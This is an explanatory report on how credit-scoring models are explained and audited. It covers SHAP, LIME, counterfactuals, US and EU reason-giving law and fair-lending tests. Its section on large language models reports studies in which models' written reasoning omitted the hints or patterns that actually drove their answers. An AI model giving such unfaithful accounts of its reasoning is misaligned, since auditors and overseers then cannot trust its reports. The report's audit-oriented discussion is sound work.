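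The weights of a readable model can still be hard to interpret. If income and existing debt tend to rise together, a regression may give one of them an odd weight because the other already provides most of the same information. A model made up of 300 curves is also too much for anyone to take in at once.

### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used post hoc method. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and the difference between one applicant's predicted risk and the average as the payoff.

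Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant and 30% for an applicant the lender refuses. The model's three inputs are debt, missed payments and account age. SHAP divides the difference of 20 percentage points among them.

The program does this by calculating what the model would predict from only some of the facts about the applicant. It keeps his own values for those inputs, fills in the rest from other applicants' records, and averages the resulting predictions.

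| Inputs known | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Debt | 16% |
| Missed payments | 18% |
| Account age | 12% |
| Debt and missed payments | 27% |
| Debt and account age | 18% |
| Missed payments and account age | 20% |
| All three | 30% |

The amount debt adds to the prediction depends on the order in which the facts are considered. If debt comes first, it raises the prediction from 10% to 16%, or 6 points. If missed payments are already known, debt raises it from 18% to 27%, or 9 points. Shapley's rule averages debt's contribution over all six possible orders.

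Debt comes first in two of the orders and adds 6 points each time. It adds 9 when it follows missed payments alone and 6 when it follows account age alone. In the remaining two orders it comes last and adds 10. The same steps for the other inputs give:

- **Debt:** (6 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 10 + 10) / 6 = 7.83
- **Missed payments:** (8 + 8 + 11 + 8 + 12 + 12) / 6 = 9.83
- **Account age:** (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 2.33

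Before rounding, these sum to exactly 20. The general formula for the contribution of input $i$, as set out by Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ holds one input and 1/3 when $S$ holds two.

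Missed payments contributed 9.83 points, but the table shows that replacing the man's missed payments with those of other applicants lowers the prediction by 12 points on average, from 30% to 18%. The contribution therefore doesn't measure how far his risk would fall if his payment record were ordinary. The two figures differ because the inputs interact. Debt alone adds 6 points and missed payments alone add 8, but together they add 17, and Shapley's rule splits the extra 3 between them. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared him only with approved applicants, whose average risk might be 4%, there would be 26 points to divide, possibly in different proportions.

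The sum is hard to compute for real models because, with $d$ inputs, the formula needs $2^{d-1}$ groups for each input. That is 4 groups for three inputs and over 500 million for thirty. A fast exact method exists for tree ensembles. For other models, programs usually sample some of the groups and fill in missing values from a limited set of other people, often about 100. Filling in values can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old bank account, and the model's predictions for them count towards the result.

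### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one applicant. It relies on the idea that even a complicated curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

The program makes many altered copies of the application, with debt a little higher or income a little lower, and runs each copy through the lender's model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, normally a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives more importance to the copies that most resemble the original. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the task as finding the simple formula $g$ that minimises

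$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\bigl[f(x') - g(x')\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(x')$ is the lender's model applied to a copy $x'$, $\pi_x(x')$ measures how close the copy is to the original application $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity.

Someone has to decide how similar a copy must be to the applicant to count. Suppose a model's risk estimate jumps once debt passes $20,000, and the applicant owes $18,000. If only copies with debt within $1,000 of the applicant's count, debt will seem irrelevant. If the range is $5,000, debt may appear to be the main factor. Each explanation describes the model correctly over its range, but the applicant would draw opposite conclusions from them.

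### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The program searches for an application $x'$ that the model would approve and that is as near as possible to the real one. "Near" again needs a definition, since there is no natural way to compare $1,000 of debt with a year of account history.

Counterfactuals are attractive because applicants can act on them, but doing so takes some guesswork. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She earns and saves $5,000 more a year, and reapplies at 34. She has assumed that a higher income can't hurt her application, that being two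 years older makes no difference, and that a balance above $14,000 is as good as exactly $14,000. A complex model can violate all of these assumptions, so she could be refused again even though the bank's original statement was true.

They propose adding a card to the explanation that tells the applicant how far she can rely on it. In an example built on German credit data, the card advises her to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, but only if she does not also open a checking account, and that changing jobs might alter the result. This is much more useful than the counterfactual alone. However, the example uses a single decision tree, where such limits are easy to find. They would be harder to work out for an ensemble of hundreds of trees, and the range in which the advice holds might be too small to be worth printing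 on the card.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. They proved that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however large. Explanations of credit models can still be informative, because lenders can restrict what their models do. Some lenders, for example, ensure that the risk estimate never falls as missed payments rise. An auditor who has confirmed such a restriction can conclude more from the same explanation.

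### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

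To measure this, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One measure is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists that share three inputs score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the same order or the same direction of effect. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, perhaps because it has 20 inputs and COMPAS has only seven. Neural networks produced at least as much disagreement as logistic regression.

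Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. For example, if predicted risk rises with debt up to $30,000 and then stays flat, SHAP and LIME can differ on an applicant who owes $60,000. SHAP compares her with people who mostly owe less, so it gives debt a large contribution. LIME, with a narrow neighbourhood, gives debt almost none, because a few thousand dollars more or less would not change her predicted risk. An auditor who sees both results learns something about the model, but an applicant who receives only one in a letter can't tell which kind of comparison produced it.

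Practitioners lack a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

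### Running the same method twice

SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang and colleagues held the model and the applicant fixed and repeated the calculation five times, each time drawing a different 100 people to fill in missing values. In one example from the German Credit dataset, the model predicted with high confidence that the applicant was a bad risk. The top reasons were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

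That example is extreme. With the same type of model, a neural network designed for tables of data, the leading reason stayed first in about 96% of runs on German Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger set of 45,000 borrowers, it stayed first in only 70%, and two runs on the same borrower produced different leading reasons 43% of the time. A more refined way of choosing the 100 people reduced the 43% to 32%. The contributions hardly changed between runs, but many were so close in size that small changes altered their ranking. When a lender reports only the top few reasons, those small differences lead to different letters.

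Hwang and colleagues found that using a small, fixed summary of the other borrowers instead of a random sample made repeated runs much more alike, but the results often differed from those obtained with all the borrowers in the training data. With a single decision tree, the top three reasons from the summary differed substantially from those of the full calculation in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. An auditor who checks only whether the explanations are repeatable would therefore prefer the less accurate method.

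Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used XGBoost, a popular program for making tree ensembles, to train 100 models on records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005. The models differed only in the random numbers used in training, and they predicted default almost equally well. Lin and Wang ranked each model's 79 inputs by their total SHAP contribution across all accounts. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, but one indicator of repayment status ranged from 15th to 61st place.

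Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 in this study. It was that high partly because dozens of unimportant inputs ranked near the bottom every time. A validator who saw only this figure would miss the instability in the middle of the rankings. The study also ranked inputs for the portfolio as a whole, and the reasons for one person's refusal may well be less stable.

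The type of model seems to matter a lot. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a Kendall's W of 0.99 for XGBoost across 30 samples of 200 cases, but only about 0.5 for two kinds of neural network. Each model had its own version of SHAP, so some of the difference may come from the explanation software. Still, a lender that wants to use SHAP has a good reason to prefer tree ensembles to neural networks.

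The most realistic test of these tools gave a more favourable result. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, to test tools from seven companies alongside free ones. Every tool was used to explain the same models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers had trained these models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They judged the tools on whether they identified inputs that were related to the model's predictions, whether different tools identified the same inputs, and whether the results helped with practical tasks in three areas of regulation: notices to refused applicants, discrimination and model risk management.

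In each area, some tools found relevant information about the models, but no tool or approach was best at everything. An auditor therefore learns very little from knowing that a lender uses SHAP. The lender should be able to show that it has tested its chosen tool on its own model for the intended purpose.

### When the lender has something to hide

The discussion so far assumes that the lender wants a true explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this assumption fails just when the law requires explanations. Developers who debug their own model want to find its faults, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that the customer can't contest.

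A single decision can have many true explanations, so the bank could give the least embarrassing one without lying. On the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant when they used a common type of model. The bank could also change which explanations are available by choosing between models that perform about equally well. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree ensemble also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. With SHAP, the bank could pick the comparison group, and in a simple constructed example this shifted nearly all of the attribution from one input to another.

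A dishonest lender could also deliberately hide discrimination from these methods. Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models whose explanations looked harmless, by exploiting the way LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial applications. In their German Credit experiment, the original model based its decisions on gender alone. After they disguised it, LIME ranked a harmless input, loan payment as a share of income, as most important for 91% of test applicants. For 85%, SHAP no longer ranked gender first.

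The model had to change its decisions for about a fifth of the German test applicants to fool SHAP, while the version that fooled LIME changed none. Models built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so using both methods gives some protection. But an auditor would do better to look at the decisions themselves, because comparing approval rates for men and women would have exposed these models at once.

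Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that an examiner with enough access to test whether an explanation is right may as well test the decisions and skip the explanation. That seems right for discrimination, where the question is about groups, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know why she was refused. It would help her if the lender had to choose its explanation method, settings and comparison group in advance, so that it couldn't select them to produce a convenient answer after she complained. The lender would still have some freedom in choosing the model.

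The experiments show that lenders could manipulate explanations, and that the explanation alone would not reveal the manipulation. The experiments do not show how often lenders do this.

### Should lenders use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining opaque models when the stakes are high is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. She thinks developers should build interpretable models for these decisions from the start. A complete explanation of an opaque model would be as complicated as the model itself, so a simpler one has to leave something out. It will therefore be wrong about some applicants, and nobody knows which.

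Rudin also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, questions whether any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable one. If she is right, lenders that use opaque models give up interpretability without gaining accuracy.

The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) counts XGBoost among the best performers in credit scoring, but notes that it is hard to tell how much any single input contributes when hundreds of trees each combine several. Better predictions can also benefit applicants, who gain little from a clear explanation of a mistaken refusal. Blattner and Spiess note that better predictions could bring credit to people who would repay and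 spare others loans they can't afford.

Researchers usually measure the gain by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets and found that ensembles consistently gained 3 to 5 points. So if logistic regression ranked 75 of every 100 such pairs correctly, an ensemble might rank 78 to 80 correctly.

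That gap is worth real money on a large portfolio, but it is measured against logistic regression, which is far from the best readable model. Additive models are also readable and can capture curved relationships. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes one of them, the explainable boosting machine, as competitive with XGBoost on standard datasets that include credit card fraud. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) cites further evidence from finance that some interpretable models perform very well with little trade-off. The gap that matters for Rudin's argument, between the best opaque model and the best readable one, is therefore probably smaller than 3 to 5 points, and may be close to zero on some portfolios.

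Some designs fall in between. A lender can keep a logistic regression and add a few simple rules taken from decision trees, which captures some interactions and leaves every term visible. It can also keep a tree ensemble but force predicted risk to move in a sensible direction with each input. This prevents some of the worse surprises for applicants who follow a counterfactual, though it doesn't make the ensemble readable.

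Defenders of complex models add that there are ways to keep control of a model other than understanding every step, and the trade-off that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for banks rests on this idea. Practitioners seem to agree. The 20 finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed said any system must be accurate and compliant, and saw one that failed either condition as a liability, however transparent it was. Supposedly interpretable models can also make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes, as they did in an experiment that Krishna and colleagues cite.

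Rudin's case is strong for ordinary consumer lending, where the data come in tables, the measured gains from opaque models are modest, and refused applicants need reasons. It is weaker as a case for banning opaque models. A sensible compromise would require the lender to build the best readable model it can, measure the performance gap on its own applicants, and use the opaque model only if the difference justifies the extra checking. An auditor could verify each step. The gap depends on the data, so the 2015 benchmark can't show how large it would be for a particular lender.

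### Large language models

No model whose workings a person can follow handles bank statements and letters as well as a large language model. But large language models can produce explanations in plain English, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can seem to be what an auditor wants.

A model's written reasoning is useful as a record. If it mentions an income of $25,000 and the application says $52,000, the auditor has found an error. If it mentions the applicant's nationality, that is a serious warning. But the reasoning need not include whatever actually drove the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed this by rearranging the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

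Models trained to reason at length did better, but not well enough for an audit. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. Still, reasoning that doesn't mention a factor is weak evidence that the model ignored it. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so an auditor may not see the full text.

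A better check is to change a fact that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the decision changes. Because a language model's answers can vary by chance, the auditor has to run each version many times and compare the rates.

Interpretability tools are used to examine the model's internal activity instead. A probe is a small program trained to detect whether that activity contains some piece of information, such as the applicant's likely ethnicity. Detecting the information doesn't prove that the model used it, since much of what a model represents may have no effect on its decision. Researchers can test for an effect by suppressing or strengthening the internal signal and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, they have good evidence that the signal influences the decision. If they find nothing, the model may still rely on the information in a form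 that their tools miss.

As of late 2026, no such tool fully explains why a large model reached a particular decision, so an auditor can use these tools to investigate a specific suspicion but not to certify that a model is sound. They also require white-box access, which a bank that rents its model from an outside developer usually can't give. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes the parameters, it remains hard to predict how the model will behave or what its limits are.

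Some firms use a language model only to write the explanation, while an ordinary credit model makes the decision. Evite and colleagues describe institutions experimenting with systems that turn SHAP values into paragraphs for call-centre staff or compliance officers, and warn that such text may be plausible without matching the credit model's logic. An auditor can easily compare the paragraph with the SHAP values it came from, but this doesn't show whether those values describe the credit model properly, and fluent prose makes people less likely to check.

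## Giving customers the reasons for a decision

A customer who is refused a car loan is entitled to reasons in both the United States and the European Union. An American lender must give the reasons in writing even if the customer doesn't ask, but a few words per reason are enough. A European lender that leaves the decision to a model must explain it if the customer asks, in enough detail for the customer to contest it.

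### What a US lender must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal law against discrimination in lending. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also expected that applicants could then correct mistakes or improve their credit. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains.

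Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, the notice must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that she missed the qualifying score, so "your estimated risk was 9% and our limit is 6%" would not be enough, even if true.

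The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even a puzzling one such as the age of the car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. The omission matters little when the reason is missed payments, but an applicant told only "number of accounts" would have to guess whether she has too many or too few.

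When a model and a person share the decision, the reasons in the refusal letter must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passed the model but a loan officer refused her, the letter must state what the officer objected to. If the model found her borderline and an officer then refused her, the letter must give reasons from both stages. An auditor therefore has to find out where each application failed before judging the letter.

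A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and up to four, sometimes five, key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the credit score, not the lender's decision, so copying them into the letter does not satisfy ECOA. An auditor can check for this mistake without examining the model.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Lenders commonly use reason codes, which are standard phrases linked to the model's inputs. Software works out which inputs counted most against the applicant, looks up the matching phrases and prints the top few. To measure how much an input counted against an applicant, the lender has to compare that applicant with someone else.

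The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender using a scorecard to choose which reasons to give a rejected applicant. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
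|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 50 | **30** | 35 | 15 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 42 | 27 | 40 | **25** |
| Account age | 10 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 117 | 72 | 95 | 50 |

Her main problem is debt when she is compared with people who barely pass, but missed payments when she is compared with the average applicant. The results differ because people who barely pass do much better than the average applicant on debt (50 points against 35) but only slightly better on missed payments (42 against 40).

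With only three factors, the lender could list them all, and their order would matter little. But if a scorecard has a dozen factors and the letter lists only four, the choice of comparison can determine whether the applicant is told about a particular factor.

The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of these. Because the two can give different results, a lender has a lot of discretion, and the commentary doesn't require it to commit to one method in advance. An auditor should ask when the lender chose its method and whether it uses the same one for everybody.

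On a scorecard, SHAP values equal the shortfalls in the table if the lender uses the same comparison group, because the score is the sum of the points for each factor. A tree ensemble has no points per factor, so there are no shortfalls to check the SHAP values against. Using SHAP with one of the two comparison groups seems a reasonable extension of the rule, but it is unclear from the commentary whether the results count as "substantially similar".

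The reasons a lender gives also depend on how it groups the model's inputs. Suppose a model has five measures of card debt, each with a shortfall of 6, and one measure of missed payments with a shortfall of 20. Missed payments come first if the lender ranks the inputs separately, but debt comes first, with 30, if it adds the debt measures together. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample letters, says a lender that considers bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should treat them separately in the letter. This is easy to apply to a scorecard but much harder to apply to a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs.

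Finally, the lender has to put the factor into words. One of the sample letters has a checklist of 23 reasons and a space for others. If the true reason is missing from the list, the lender must write it in, because ticking the closest item does not comply. Another sample, meant for credit scoring, lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", without specifying which applicants.

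### The CFPB circulars on complex models

Regulation B predates machine learning in lending, and the CFPB issued two circulars on how it applies to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders must give accurate reasons even when their algorithms are too opaque to yield them, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In effect, lenders could not use models they could not explain accurately.

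The CFPB added in an endnote to the circular that a lender relying on post hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The circular includes no method or threshold for this validation.

The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register (2024), addressed reasons that are vague or don't match the actual basis for a decision. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, a letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender considers profession a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or goods. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged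 that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 documents withdrawn that day. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

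The duty to give reasons still applies. The circulars were statements of policy that never bound lenders, and some of their content, such as the warning about ticking the closest item, comes from Regulation B's own appendix and commentary. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from July 2026, but the three changes listed in a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, do not concern this duty. They remove disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and place new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) also conclude in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that the amendments left the requirement for specific reasons unchanged.

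Regulation B still contains no exemption for complicated models. Lenders have lost the worked examples and the note on validation, and they have less to fear from the CFPB. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still enforce the law, and the NCLC has published advice for consumer lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court. An auditor should take the criteria from Regulation B and its commentary, and treat the circulars as a well-argued interpretation of those texts.

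### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble mentions a right to an explanation but isn't binding, and legal scholars argued for years over whether the right existed.

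There was also disagreement about which decisions Article 22 covered. Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency and make the final decision themselves. The agency could claim that Article 22 did not apply to it because it had only calculated a number, and the lender could claim the same because a person there had made the decision. In the case that tested this, a German lender refused credit to an applicant because of a score from the agency SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the score worked, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

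How strongly lending decisions depend on an applicant's score is a question of fact that an auditor could help to answer. If loan officers approved almost nobody below a certain score, their involvement would not count for much.

The CJEU addressed the content of the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it cited trade secrecy to withhold anything more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the agency disclosed nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act.

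A second Austrian court then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

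The Court of Justice held that the customer has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and more than a US lender has to provide.

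An auditor with everything on the expert's list could recalculate the score, and the ruling on trade secrets gives an independent body a chance to do so. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not permit this. The conflict rarely arises with American letters because they don't reveal points or weights.

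Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so it could help applicants whose files a loan officer actually reviewed. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and credit applicants can't use it until the Act's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

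### What an auditor can check

The auditor can check whether the stated reasons match the model by rerunning a sample of refusals through the version of the model that made each decision and comparing the results with the refusal letters. If the model is a scorecard, the match should be exact. If it is a tree ensemble, the auditor should also repeat the explanation several times, because Hwang and colleagues found that two runs on the same borrower can produce different leading reasons.

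An auditor can detect some mismatches between explanation and decision without access to the model. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the agency gave the woman information, including her score, that showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Austrian court saw this and other clear signs that the information was contrary to the facts. The Court of Justice made no finding on the point because it interprets the law and does not decide the dispute. One case can't show how common such contradictions are, but an auditor can search for them with little effort by checking whether each explanation points in the same direction as the decision.

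The comparison is impossible if the lender can't reconstruct the decision. Guda and colleagues describe a system of AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Internal auditors found logs of what the agents had done but could not trace them to individual applicants' cases. By default, none of the agent software kept a record of each decision that could support a letter of reasons. This account covers one firm's system and comes from people who worked on it, but any lender that splits a decision among several agents could have the same problem.

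Specificity is easier to test. The auditor can check how many inputs share each phrase in the lender's table of reason codes. If "insufficient credit experience" covers a short history, a recent change of bank and a preference for prepaid cards, people refused for different reasons are getting the same letter. Comparing a sample of letters with the inputs behind them would expose substitutions, such as a letter that says "income" when the input was "profession".

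Fixing the problems given as reasons may not change the decision. Suppose the lender sends the scorecard applicant only her top two reasons, which by either comparison are debt and missed payments. If she raised her points on both to the average of people just above the pass mark, her total would go from 45 to 102, and the lender would still refuse her. To pass, she would also need to match their average on account age, which would bring her total to 117.

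Her letter would still comply with Regulation B, which requires the principal reasons for a decision but not an explanation of how to get approved. An auditor should therefore report this result separately from any breach of the rule. The result is more directly relevant to whether an explanation is adequate in the EU, where the Court has suggested telling people how different data would have changed the outcome.

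The same test can show whether the listed reasons are the principal ones. The auditor resets the listed factors to values typical of approved applicants and counts how many refusals become approvals. The auditor then does the same with an equal number of factors that the letters left out. If the unlisted factors reverse about as many decisions as the listed ones, the lender is probably giving people the wrong reasons.

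## Testing decisions for discrimination

A lender can give every refused applicant accurate reasons and still refuse one group far more often than another. No single refusal letter would show this, so an auditor has to compare refusal rates across groups.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A model that uses race as an input, or an input that merely stands in for race, would be an example. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone harms one group more than others, whatever the lender intended. US courts and agencies have usually judged it in three steps, asking whether the practice harms one group disproportionately, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether another practice could serve that need with less harm. The standard tests follow these steps. Federal agencies had stopped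 applying disparate impact to most consumer loans by 2026, but it still applies to mortgages and in many states.

### What goes into a test

The auditor needs to know each applicant's outcome and group. The outcome can be an approval, an interest rate or the model's raw risk score. The choice of outcome matters because a cutoff can widen or narrow the gap between groups. Two groups with similar average scores may have very different approval rates if many members of one group fall just below the cutoff.

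US lenders mostly may not ask applicants about their race unless the loan is a mortgage, so testers usually have to estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where she lives. If $s$ is the surname, $a$ the area and $g$ a racial group, then

$$P(g \mid s,a) = \frac{P(g \mid s)\,P(a \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h \mid s)\,P(a \mid h)}$$

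where the sum runs over all groups $h$. Suppose half the people with her surname are Black and half are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. The probability that she is Black is then 0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005), or 80%.

If the tester labels everyone like her as Black, a fifth of the labels will be wrong, which can change the result of a test. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If 20% of those labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the measured rates will be about 59% and 48%. The Black approval rate will appear to be 81% of the white rate, when it is really 75%.

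This calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to approval, which may be false. The method tends to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas. If they are better off than other Black applicants, leaving them out makes the gap look larger than it is. Some groups are not tested at all. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an audit of an online lending platform, did not test for gaps affecting American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants because Relman Colfax, the law firm that carried it out, considered the estimates for them too unreliable.

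### Measuring the gap

The impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If the rates are 45% and 60%, the ratio is 0.75. American employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 is worrying. Relman Colfax used a threshold of 0.90, which also flags smaller gaps.

The ratio can miss a problem when nearly everyone gets approved. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio is 0.99, although members of the second group are twice as likely to be refused.

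For interest rates and scores, testers often use the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) across all applicants. If Black borrowers pay 22% on average, white borrowers pay 20%, and the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, the result is 0.25. Relman Colfax treated a difference in interest rates as large enough to matter only when this measure exceeded 0.30, so this lender would pass, even though the average Black borrower would pay about $200 more a year on a $10,000 loan.

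Relman Colfax also required a gap to be statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it. With 40 applicants in each group, a difference between 60% and 45% could easily be due to chance.

Relman Colfax deliberately did not adjust these measures for differences in credit risk, because a lender may be able to measure a legitimate factor in a less harmful way. Other measures adjust for risk and can give a different result from the impact ratio for the same decisions.

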